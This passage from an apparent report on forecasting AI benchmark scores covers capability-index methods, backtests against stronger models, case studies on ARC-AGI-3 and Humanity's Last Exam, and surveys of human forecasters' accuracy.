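
Lewis also found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. If that reflects how new tests are built, a slope taken from all the older benchmarks will be too shallow, and forecasts for stronger models will be too low. Lewis mentions another possible explanation. Most of the data come from recent models, and older tests may look shallow only because those models score near the ceiling on them.

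### Faulty questions and guessing

The basic curve runs from 0% to 100%, but on many benchmarks no model can reach 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. On multiple-choice tests, guessing also gives a score well above zero. Ho and colleagues mention both problems. A forecaster can allow for them by using

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

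Suppose one in ten questions on the invented benchmark gives no credit for a correct answer, so the ceiling is 90%. Refitting the line with this ceiling lowers the forecast from 73% to 68% at a capability of 165, and from 93% to 85% at 175. The launch scores are too low to show where the ceiling is, so the forecaster has to get it from an audit of the questions or guess it from similar tests.

### A steady trend

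Epoch AI finds that the frontier for non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025, compared with 14 for reasoning models. If the invented benchmark came out when the frontier was at 150, the forecast for a year later would be 38% at the slower rate and 69% at the faster one. Ho and colleagues say progress might slow because companies may not be able to keep increasing computing power so quickly. Progress might also speed up if AI systems take over more of the research.

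Part of the recent acceleration may come from a change in what the index measures. Lewis points out that many of the benchmarks added since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Adding such tests would make newer models look further ahead of older ones. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, but if the argument is right, 14 points a year is too fast a rate to project for a new benchmark that tests other skills.

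The estimated annual rate also depends on the data used. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the model 100 times, the rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the fits. Including the sparse results from before 2023 lowered the rate from 0.55 to 0.42 units, or from about 13 ECI points a year to 10.

One reader of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* asked how the scale would adapt once current benchmarks were saturated, and thought that leaving out models from before 2023 was a mistake. Epoch AI replied that it had left them out because they had too few scores for reliable estimates. It planned to keep the two anchor models at 130 and 150 as it added new benchmarks, and it already kept saturated tests such as GSM8K and MMLU in the data.

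Other critics worry that developers may publish only their best results, which would make new models look stronger on the index than they are and make forecasts for a new benchmark too high. Epoch AI says it reduces this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, and that it reports both regardless of the outcome. It concedes that the index can overrate models whose developers optimize for particular benchmarks.

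Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks on which major developers have reported scores with those on which they haven't. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units (about three ECI points) higher on the first group. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences that large, so the result isn't good evidence of optimization. Scores could still rise slightly once developers start preparing for a new benchmark.

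### What the Rosetta Stone authors forecast

Ho and colleagues stopped after the second step, forecasting capability but not scores on any single benchmark. Frontier capability had been rising by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending that trend put the frontier at about 4.4 units by October 2028, a rise equal to three more jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. This is roughly 192 on the ECI scale, close to the 195 from extending Epoch AI's current trend line to the same month.

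They also checked what the method would have predicted at the start of September 2024. The line slightly underestimated progress over the following year, and did worse when it included results from before 2023. They chose this date as a difficult test because it fell just before the first reasoning models came out. Every model that advanced the frontier after that was a reasoning model, and the earlier trend could not have predicted their arrival.

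Ho and colleagues mention using the method for individual benchmarks, especially those with few results, but advise first checking that models' differing strengths aren't a major issue on that benchmark. If they are, the researchers suggest that extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may be better. On the day of release, a forecaster has too few scores to run that check or to extrapolate.

### Hindsight in the index

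Testing the three-step method on an older benchmark with today's index makes the method look better than it is, because a later model's index value may already include the score that the test is supposed to predict. Such a test takes a benchmark released a year or two ago, fits the curve to its launch scores, looks up a later model in today's index and compares the predicted score with the real one.

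Suppose a later model has four scores in the index. Three of them put its capability at 160, and the fourth, on the invented benchmark, is 90%, which alone would put it at 172. If all four count equally, the model's index value is 163. The curve predicts 54% at 160 and 66% at 163, so using the later index reduces the error from 36 points to 24. The error falls because the later index already includes the score being predicted, not because the forecasting method has improved.

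The leak can also be indirect, because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, and a model's value can change even if nobody has tested it again. Later scores on a benchmark change its estimated difficulty and slope, which changes the estimated values of the models tested at its launch. OpenAI's o3-pro was at 148.75 in the table accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, but had fallen to 147.51 by September 2026. GPT-5 nano rose from 138.81 in an early edition to 141.11. With the slope from the invented example, a 2.3-point change like GPT-5 nano's would shift a prediction by 0.38 logits, or up to nine percentage points. Some of these changes may come from revisions to the method rather than new scores, but a forecaster at the time wouldn't have known about either.

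A fair backtest has to use the index as it stood on the forecast date, either from a saved copy or by refitting it to the scores that were public by then. The index values given above for the four models tested on ARC-AGI-3 come from September 2026, six months after the benchmark's release, so a fair backtest couldn't use them. The projected rate must also come from data available on the forecast date. Someone forecasting in early September 2024 had no reasoning models from which to estimate the rate of 14 points a year. Ho and colleagues hid the later part of the trend in their check, but they don't mention refitting the earlier capabilities without the later scores.

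As with the BenchPress test on later releases, the person doing the backtest needs to know when each score was published, not just when each model was released.

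## How accurate are such projections for models stronger than those in the data?

When researchers hide a random part of a score matrix, the hidden scores come from models about as strong as those behind the visible scores. A forecast made at launch concerns stronger models, so a fair test has to fit the forecasting method to weaker models and check its predictions for stronger ones. The BenchPress test on newly released models did this only in part, since a new release isn't always stronger than earlier models.

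### Principal components from weaker models

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) examines whether principal components can predict how stronger models will do on other tasks. It uses scores for 77 open models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval (a set of programming problems). The first component explains nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%, so the paper replaces each model's eight scores with its values on those three components.

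For each new task, they fitted

logit(score) = α + β₁PC₁ + β₂PC₂ + β₃PC₃

where PC₁ to PC₃ are the model's three numbers and the α and β's belong to the task. This is the capability curve with three capabilities instead of one. A model that is unusually good at programming can therefore get a higher prediction on a task that rewards programming than its general level would suggest.

The researchers fitted the formula to the 47 models trained with no more computing power than Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and tested it on the other 30. They also derived the components from those 47 models alone. They published their fitted formulas in May 2024, and in September they checked them against 20 models released since, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

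Four of the tasks came from BIG-bench and were considered "emergent", meaning that small models score close to chance and larger ones suddenly do well. Many of the 47 weaker models already had nearly perfect scores on the two arithmetic tasks, so Ruan and colleagues cut the limit on computing power to a quarter of its original value to make the test harder. The table gives root-mean-square errors, which are in score points, like the mean absolute error, but give more weight to large misses. The figures include models released after May.

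| Task | Error when predicting from training compute | Error when predicting from three components |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the older basis for such predictions. Owen used it in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), pooling public models from different families. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Owen could predict average performance on BIG-bench but not performance on its individual tasks. Averaging over many tasks cancels out their peculiarities. A new benchmark made of one kind of puzzle lacks this averaging, so its predictability is probably closer to that of an individual task.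 Ho and colleagues, citing Owen, write that forecasts are especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve. Scores on hard new benchmarks usually start below that part.

Compute predicts scores less accurately than the components do because models from different families can score very differently even when trained with the same amount of compute. The components reflect that difference directly.

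The components also predicted scores on three harder benchmarks: GPQA, the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, and BBH, a selection of hard BIG-bench tasks. Errors on the stronger models were about 3 to 5 points, compared with 5 to 16 for predictions from compute. But Ruan and colleagues chose benchmarks on which at least some existing models already did noticeably better than chance, and they raised the compute limit so that the fit included more of those models. A forecaster can't do either when a benchmark launches if every existing model scores near chance.

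### One component or three?

The number of components made a large difference. On three-digit subtraction, before Ruan and colleagues added the later models, the error was 13 points with three components, 60 with one, and 27 when predicting from compute. On word unscrambling, it was 5 points with three components and 16 with one. The difference was smaller on the Persian questions, where the error was 4 points with three components and 5 with one. Adding a fourth component made most predictions worse.

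Projecting scores from a capability index carries the same risk, because an index is close to the one-component version. A single number per model seems to be enough for some tasks and badly misleading for others, and a forecaster can't tell from a few launch scores which kind a new benchmark is. Three components are hard to fit to so few scores, because each new benchmark then has four unknowns to estimate.

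Ruan and colleagues chose three principal components partly because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments, so the errors they report are slightly too low. They also published their formulas in advance, which partly guards against this bias. When later models were included, the error on GSM8K problems answered without step-by-step reasoning rose from about 2.7 to 5.1 points, and they acknowledge that these predictions were a bit off. With step-by-step reasoning, the error rose only from 6.9 to 7.7 points.

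They also predicted scores on two benchmarks for AI agents, which have to take many actions in a row to complete a task. They held out the top tenth of models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard). The errors were about 1.5 and 6 points. The held-out models scored more than 10 points above the others, so predicting their scores required real extrapolation, but there were only three predictions.

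All these results concern the last step of a projection, turning a known capability into a score. The stronger models already had scores on the eight standard benchmarks, so their three numbers were known. A dozen or more weaker models also had scores on each new task. Someone forecasting next year's frontier score on the day a new task is released has neither set of scores.

### Starting from the release date

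Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to predict a benchmark score from a model's release date or training compute, which a forecaster might know or assume for a future model. Two predict the score directly, using an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict a measure of general capability, then convert that into a score.

The two capability measures were the first principal component of benchmark scores and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A model's Elo rating rises when it wins votes, especially against highly rated opponents. The rating doesn't depend on benchmark results and, unlike a test score, has no maximum.

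The routes that use a capability measure work much like the three-step method, with a straight line for capability and an S-shaped curve for the score. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the line only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten (or, when the line was fitted against compute, no model trained with less compute). They fitted the curve to all models, assuming that capability translates into scores the same way at the frontier as elsewhere.

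The backtest used 38 models with scores on six benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. It sorted the models by release date into four equal groups, then fitted each route to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth. When the capability measures were checked on their own, the principal component was computed without the target benchmark and from only the data available up to that point, so it couldn't contain the score it was predicting.

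The table gives the root-mean-square errors of the full routes, in points, for frontier models.

| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting scores from the release date via the principal component gave the smallest error, about a third less than predicting them directly from the date. This is the best published evidence here for estimating general capability first instead of extending each benchmark's own trend. Predicting from the release date via Elo came second. Predicting from compute via Elo was the worst of the six methods, although Elo was a good predictor when the researchers tested it alone. There were so few frontier models that one or two large errors could determine the ranking.

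In a test of only the step that converts a known quantity into a score, covering all models and not just the frontier, the errors were 6.8 points for the principal component, 8.0 for Elo, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for release date. Release date is a poor predictor for an arbitrary model, since weak models come out all the time, but it works better at the frontier, where it reflects both growing compute and improving methods.

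An error of 8.2 points is encouraging, but it isn't an estimate of the error for a new benchmark. Even in the first round, roughly a quarter of the 38 models had scores on each benchmark, so there were nine or ten points for fitting the curve. Some test periods lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer ones. Nearly all the models also predated reasoning models, so the backtest didn't include a change in how developers build models.

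The leaderboard runs every model in the same way, which removes another source of error. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the simple software that Pimpale and colleagues wrote to let models use a computer, and 62.2% with the best public software for the same model. That difference is more than three times the backtest error. They therefore forecast early 2026 scores on three agent benchmarks separately for simple and highly tuned setups where they had the data. They used Elo for those forecasts because nearly every frontier model has a rating, but many lack a full set of benchmark scores.

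### A harsher test, within single benchmarks

A different line of research shows that a good method can quickly fail on stronger models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a model's score on a benchmark from its answers to at most 50 of the questions. The comparison covered 19 benchmarks, each with full results from at least 84 models.

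These methods predict a model's result on a benchmark from its answers to some of the questions, using other models' answers to all of them. The errors below therefore don't show how accurate a forecast from older benchmarks would be. But most of the methods learn a pattern from known models and apply it to new ones, as matrix completion does.

The simplest method is to give the new model a random sample of questions and use its share of correct answers to estimate its overall score. Another method feeds the answers into a regression trained on earlier models to predict the overall score. A model that gets the more predictive questions right then receives a higher estimate than one that gets the same number of easy questions right. When models were split at random into known and new, the regression cut the error by an average of 37%. Trying 10,000 samples and keeping the best did only a little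 better, so choosing the questions carefully mattered much less than learning how to weigh the answers.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the methods only on the weaker half of the models and used them to predict the scores of the top 30%. The table compares average absolute errors, in points, for five of the methods using 50 questions.

| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
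| Share of correct answers | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Low-rank matrix completion | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Corrected share of correct answers | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The error of low-rank completion quadrupled. The regression, previously one of the best methods, had roughly three times the error of simply counting correct answers. Only the last method still had a smaller average error than counting, and it was more accurate than counting on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. Even with 200 questions, the regression had an error of 11.1 points on the stronger models, compared with 2.0 for counting.

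A likely reason is that regression of this kind pulls its estimates towards the models it was fitted to. If none of them scored above 60%, the data contain no examples of the answers that go with a score of 90%. Item response theory lost much less, perhaps because it places the new model on an S-shaped curve according to its own estimated ability, which can be higher than that of any earlier model. Capability indices use the same kind of curve, so this result is mildly reassuring for projections based on them.

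The method that still helped, augmented inverse propensity weighting, uses the earlier models only to correct for luck in the sample. Suppose a model gets 60% of its sampled questions right, and a regression based on other models' answers predicts 58% for the sampled questions and 54% for the rest of the benchmark. This suggests the sample was about four points easier than the rest, so on a large benchmark the estimate falls to about 56%. If the regression is useless, the correction mostly adds noise to the plain average and does little harm. The method reduced error by only 13% on average for stronger models, compared with 30% for models similar to the earlier ones.

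Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each new model got the same questions right and wrong as the earlier models, after allowing for chance. Nearly all the methods made larger errors when this agreement was lower. Forecasters should therefore distrust any relationship tested only on weaker models, and check it against a few real results from the new model as soon as there are any.

### ARC-AGI-3 in hindsight

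None of these studies made projections from a handful of launch scores near zero. Two benchmarks with later results can illustrate such a projection. Neither calculation comes from a published study, and both use index values that weren't available when the benchmarks came out.

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was 0.50%, from Opus 4.6, which has an ECI of 155.6. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, a setup shared by every company's models. Astra's ECI is 167, which is 11.4 points higher than Opus 4.6's.

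A score of 0.50% is a logit of −5.29. With the slope of 0.166 from the invented benchmark in the previous section, a gain of 11.4 points raises the logit by 1.89 to −3.40, which is a predicted score of about 3%. The actual score was 62.7%, a logit of 0.52. A rise that large, 5.81, requires a slope of 0.51. The table adds predictions from the two real slopes that Epoch AI gives as examples.

| Slope | Where it comes from | Score predicted for Astra |
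|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | WeirdML | 1.2% |
| 0.166 | The invented benchmark | 3.2% |
| 0.21 | ARC-AGI | 5.2% |
| 0.51 | Needed to match the result | 62.7% |

Even the slope of ARC-AGI, the benchmark's predecessor, would have given a forecast more than 57 points too low.

The forecast failed in converting Astra's capability into a score. The capability itself was easier to forecast. Epoch AI's trend line was at about 165 shortly before Astra's release, although they fitted that line with data from after the benchmark's launch. Using 165 instead of 167 would have lowered the forecast only from 3% to 2%.

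The launch score was noisy, but not noisy enough to explain the miss. Epoch AI's starting assumption about noise, applied to an expected score of 0.5%, implies a standard deviation of 1.4 points, nearly three times the score. For a slope of 0.166 to lead to 62.7%, Opus 4.6 would have needed a true score of about 20%. Even if its true score was 2%, reaching 62.7% would take a slope of 0.39.

Errors in the index don't explain it either. If the real gap between the two models were 15 points, the forecast would have been 6%. If Astra's index value already includes its ARC-AGI-3 result, the value is probably a little too high, which makes the forecast look better than it should.

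Part of the difference comes from the scoring rule, which squares a model's efficiency and which a forecaster could have known about on the day of release. If we assume, as a rough simplification, that each model was equally efficient on every level, its efficiency is the square root of its score, or about 7% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for Astra. Projecting efficiency instead of the score, with the same slope of 0.166, gives 34%, and squaring that gives a forecast of 11%. This forecast is better but still about 50 points too low. The slope needed to match the result falls from 0.51 to 0.34.

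The rest might come from developers training models on similar games after the benchmark came out, from differences between the spring and September setups, or from games that really do have a narrow range of difficulty. Two scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. But the four launch scores were consistent with a steep curve, since a slope of 0.51 was only 1.2 standard errors above that of the line through them. A forecaster who accounted for that uncertainty would have given a very wide range instead of a narrow one around 3%.

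With a slope of 0.166, the benchmark's estimated difficulty is about 187 based on the launch score and about 164 based on Astra's score. This fits Ho and colleagues' suspicion that scores on the flat part of the curve make new benchmarks look harder than they are.

### Humanity's Last Exam in hindsight

Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, gives a different result. Scores depend heavily on whether a model may search the web, so a fair comparison needs scores from the same setup. On the exam's official leaderboard, which tests models without web search, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7%, its reasoning model o1 scored 8.0%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 25.3%.

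On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77, o1 of 2.28 and GPT-5 of 2.65. In ECI points, GPT-5 is about 21 above GPT-4o and 9 above o1. The predictions for GPT-5 depend on which launch scores the forecaster uses.

| Launch score used | Slope | Score predicted for GPT-5 | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.166, borrowed | 27% | +2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.166, borrowed | 47% | +22 |
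| Both | 0.094, from the two scores | 17% | −9 |

Both forecasts made with the borrowed slope are too high, while a line through the two launch scores gives a forecast that is too low. The forecast from o1 misses by so little that the direction of the error means little. If o1's index value were one point higher, the forecast would be slightly too low. The forecast from GPT-4o, a much weaker model, is far too high.

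On Humanity's Last Exam, the slope from o1 to GPT-5 is 0.15, and the slope from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is 0.12. Both are less than a third of the slope on ARC-AGI-3. A forecaster who used 0.15 for ARC-AGI-3 would have predicted just under 3% for Astra, no better than before.

These figures also call for caution. Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities of o1 and GPT-5 at high reasoning settings, where the models work longer before answering, but the leaderboard may have used other settings. GPT-4o doesn't reason this way at all, so the comparison between it and GPT-5 also spans the change in how developers build models.

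### Why two cases aren't enough

A borrowed slope missed by 2 points on one benchmark and by 60 on the other, with one error positive and the other negative. Two benchmarks are too few to establish which size of error is more common or whether errors cancel out on average, and they provide very little evidence about how widely slopes vary.

The two benchmarks aren't a random sample either. Both are famous, and models later scored well above the floor on both. Companies advertise their results on well-known benchmarks, so they have a reason to prepare for them. The same method might forecast scores that are too high on an obscure benchmark, or on one where models are still stuck near zero. Choosing benchmarks after seeing how their scores rose leaves such cases out.

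Each calculation also uses a single model as its endpoint. Astra may be unusually good at interactive puzzles for its general capability, and GPT-5 may be better or worse at exam questions than another model at 150 would be. Results from several later models would separate a benchmark's slope from one model's strengths.

To estimate the error properly, one would take every benchmark released in some period, whatever happened to its scores. One would forecast the frontier score on each benchmark at fixed times after release, such as six and twelve months, using the index and slopes as they stood on the release date, and then compare the forecasts with the actual frontier scores under the same setup. Pimpale and colleagues came closest to this design, but their benchmarks already had enough scores to fit a curve.

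## How well do people judge a new benchmark's difficulty?

The methods described so far estimate how hard a new benchmark is from its launch scores. A person can also judge its difficulty by reading the questions. This takes two separate judgments, one of how well today's models would do on the test and one of how fast later models will master it. A mathematician might see that no current model can solve a set of problems and still have no idea whether the first solutions will take one year or ten.

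Launch scores make the first judgment unnecessary on release day, at least for the models tested, so a forecaster then mainly needs the second. The first is more useful earlier, when researchers are deciding which benchmark to build.

### Predicting current scores from a description

Park and colleagues tested the first judgment with EvalCast, a collection of 2,290 results from research papers. Each result comes with a description of the task, the data, the scoring measure and the prompts, but not the dataset's name or any scores. The forecaster predicts the result on a scale from 0 to 100. All the results are for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

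Most of the forecasters were language models. The best of them, GPT-5, had a mean absolute error of 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 points on results from 2025. Guessing the average every time gave errors of 21.4 and 23.0 points. That baseline has a slight advantage because it uses the true average of the hidden scores, which a real forecaster wouldn't know.

Memory probably explains little of GPT-5's advantage. The 2025 papers came out after its training data ended, and its error was nearly the same for datasets that were new in those papers (15.1 points) as for older ones (14.7). It also predicted 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them, with an error of 15.0 points, against 25.5 for the average.

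A 15-point error matters more when the actual score is close to 0%. Predicting 65% for a model that scores 50% is an error of 0.62 logits. At the invented benchmark's slope of 0.166, that is about four ECI points, or three months of progress at the recent rate. Predicting 15.5% for a model that scores 0.5% is an error of 3.6 logits, or about a year and a half of progress. On a very hard benchmark, even noisy launch scores are probably a better guide to difficulty than a description.

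GPT-5 was better at comparing tests than at predicting their scores. When two results differed only in the part of a dataset they came from, it picked the harder part much more often than chance, especially when the real gap was large. It also responded to obvious clues. When Park and colleagues rewrote 50 descriptions to offer between 2 and 20 answer options, the predicted score fell by 15.6 points on average. They didn't check whether real scores would fall by the same amount.

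They also examined the 100 largest errors in predicting accuracy scores. In 34% of them, the prediction stayed too close to the score from random guessing. Another 32% came from underestimating how mistakes build up over several steps, and 22% came from assuming that a generally capable model would do well on everything. The last two kinds of error make a test look easier than it is, and they are a particular risk with new benchmarks for AI agents, whose tasks often take dozens of steps.

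### Seven doctoral students

Park and colleagues asked seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning to predict 20 accuracy scores each from the same descriptions. The students' predictions had a mean absolute error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average. GPT-5 predicted the same results more accurately than the students did.

With so few people and predictions, a two-point gap could be chance, and Park and colleagues call the pilot exploratory. Both target models are also old, and neither is a reasoning model, so the students' predictions might have been more or less accurate for newer models.

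The students also had less information than someone forecasting a real benchmark. A language model had written the descriptions from finished papers, and Park and colleagues checked 60 of them and gave them 3.9 out of 5 for preserving detail. A real forecaster can read sample questions and try a few on a model. Looking up related research might also help, but probably not much, since access to a search tool lowered GPT-5's error only from 14.7 to 14.0 points.

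### MATH in 2021

One of the earliest formal tests of how well people predict scores on a new benchmark used MATH, a set of competition problems released in 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group at Berkeley created MATH, commissioned a contest that summer on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters' central estimate for 30 June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. Steinhardt said in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022) that progress was much faster than predicted.

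The miss was so large partly because of timing. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model Google published on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been about six points too high instead of 38 too low. A single new model can sharply raise the best score on a new benchmark, so a forecast for a fixed date can be badly wrong even if the forecaster has the long-run pace about right. These forecasters also underestimated the long-run pace, since they predicted only 52% for June 2025.

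The contest covered three other benchmarks. Forecasters predicted a score of 57.1% on MMLU, and the actual score was 67.5%. On a video recognition test, they predicted 73.0% and the actual score was 75.3%. The actual score was lower than predicted only on a test of image recognition under deliberate attack, where they predicted 70.4% and the score was 66.6%. The results for MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, although Hypermind's software limited how wide those intervals could be.

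In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt graded a second round of forecasts, made in summer 2022 for June 2023, this time including his own. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters had the MATH result within their range, but their MMLU forecast was again far too low.

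Steinhardt had estimated MATH partly by listing the improvements he expected, such as larger models and better prompting, and guessing how many points each would add. Most of these improvements happened, but he had forgotten that newer models would also learn from more data, and that the next record-holder might have had less specialised training in mathematics than Minerva. But by then MATH had a mid-range score, so this question was easier than the one in 2021.

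### Five new benchmarks in 2025

A larger set of forecasts comes from AI Digest, a website that explains and demonstrates AI. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. It asked respondents to predict the best score on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025. All five benchmarks were less than eight months old when the survey opened, and two were less than a month old.

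The table gives the median forecasts and the outcomes. Epoch AI analysed them with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research problems with its own scale, on which the starting code scores 0 and a strong expert solution scores 1. Cybench consists of cybersecurity competition tasks, and OSWorld consists of everyday computer tasks.

| Benchmark | Age when the survey opened | Best score then | Median forecast | Outcome |
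|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Under a month | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | Under a month | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 months | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 3 months | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 7 months | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |

On the four benchmarks scored in per cent, the median forecast missed by ten points on average. That is a good result for forecasts made a year ahead, since some of the scores rose by more than 40 points in that time.

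Some of the outcomes are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench figure is for Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasts and the outcome refer to somewhat different tests.

The respondents weren't typical either. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. A sample of people who expected slower progress might have given lower forecasts. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 did forecast higher scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

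### The reasons they gave

A few dozen respondents explained their answers. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, Epoch AI found two common reasons for low forecasts. Some respondents cited the difficulty of the tasks and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. The second reason is relevant to forecasting published scores, but not to judging the benchmark's difficulty.

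Respondents disagreed about what made OSWorld's tasks hard. Those who forecast low scores thought the tasks required understanding images, a weakness of language models at the time, while those who forecast high scores saw ordinary engineering problems that more work would solve. Epoch AI considers the argument about images overstated because models can do much of OSWorld without looking at the screen, although a person reading the tasks would naturally imagine using a screen and a mouse.

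Respondents who forecast high scores on SWE-bench Verified argued that coding suited reasoning models, that companies were competing for the top score, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve. Epoch AI thinks all three arguments were right and is puzzled that the score didn't get closer to 90%, so a forecast can be off by seven points even when the reasoning behind it is sound.

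The clearest example of misjudged difficulty is an expert's forecast for FrontierMath. About a quarter of the benchmark's problems were at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. In May 2025, the writer of Epoch AI's analysis expected the best score to be well above 50% by the end of the year. In hindsight, he thinks even a forecast of 75% would have been reasonable, assuming models would solve most of the graduate-level problems. The best score was 40.7%. One reason he gives for the error is that the levels don't separate the problems models can solve from those they can't, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without doing the full mathematics.

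### Before and after o3

The nearly perfect median for FrontierMath is partly a coincidence. In late December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points below the eventual outcome before the announcement and about 10 points above it afterwards, which puts the two medians at roughly 10% and 50%. Binksmith and colleagues confirm that o3 had beaten the pre-announcement median a year ahead of time.

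The 40% median in the table combines forecasts made before and after the announcement. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists 138 ranked forecasters who answered before it and 275 who answered after. A different mix would have given a different median. If the survey had closed in mid-December, its largest error would have been on FrontierMath.

The earlier answers are the relevant ones for a forecast made at launch, because those respondents had only a few scores of 1% or 2%, sample problems they could read, and comments from leading mathematicians, who called the problems exceptionally difficult. The mathematicians were right that the problems were hard for the models of the day, but that didn't mean progress would be slow.

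The announcement affected other answers too, and forecasts for RE-Bench were generally higher afterwards. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, well above the 55% listed when the survey opened. OpenAI hadn't published a Cybench score for o3 by the following May, so respondents had to guess it from the model's other results.

### The wrong starting score

On three of the benchmarks, at least some respondents started from a score that wasn't comparable with the outcome. The 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified came from giving o3 five attempts at each task, but the survey counted only single attempts, for which the record in December was 62%. The 24% on FrontierMath was OpenAI's own measurement, while the outcome came from Epoch AI's tests, on which o3 scored at most 18.7%. On Cybench, the survey listed 35% as the best score because its organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute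 had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. It assumes respondents would have expected the same gain in logits from the comparable score as from the score they had. The FrontierMath row uses only forecasts made after o3.

| Benchmark | Starting score used | Comparable score | Median forecast | Adjusted forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 62% | 88% | 82% | 80.9% |
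| FrontierMath | 24% | 18.7% | About 50% | 42% | 40.7% |
| Cybench | 35% | 45% | 62% | 71% | 82% |

The adjustment brings two forecasts within two points of the outcome and removes almost half the error on Cybench. The close matches are partly luck, because some respondents started from 55% on SWE-bench Verified, not 71.7%, and people don't necessarily think in logits. But the calculation suggests that some of the apparent misjudgment of difficulty came from poor information about current scores. A forecaster can reduce that error by checking who measured a launch score and under what rules.

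### How sure they were

About a third of the respondents also gave 80% intervals, ranges that should contain the outcome four times out of five. The outcome fell inside 87% of the intervals for both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The average was 81%, very close to the intended 80%.

This is much better than the Hypermind contest, but the agreement is based on only five outcomes. All the intervals for one benchmark are checked against the same score, so one more surprise like the one on Cybench would have lowered the average noticeably.

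### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute has put similar questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects. Its 2022 tournament had 169 participants. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what later happened. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The last row refers to a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

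| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

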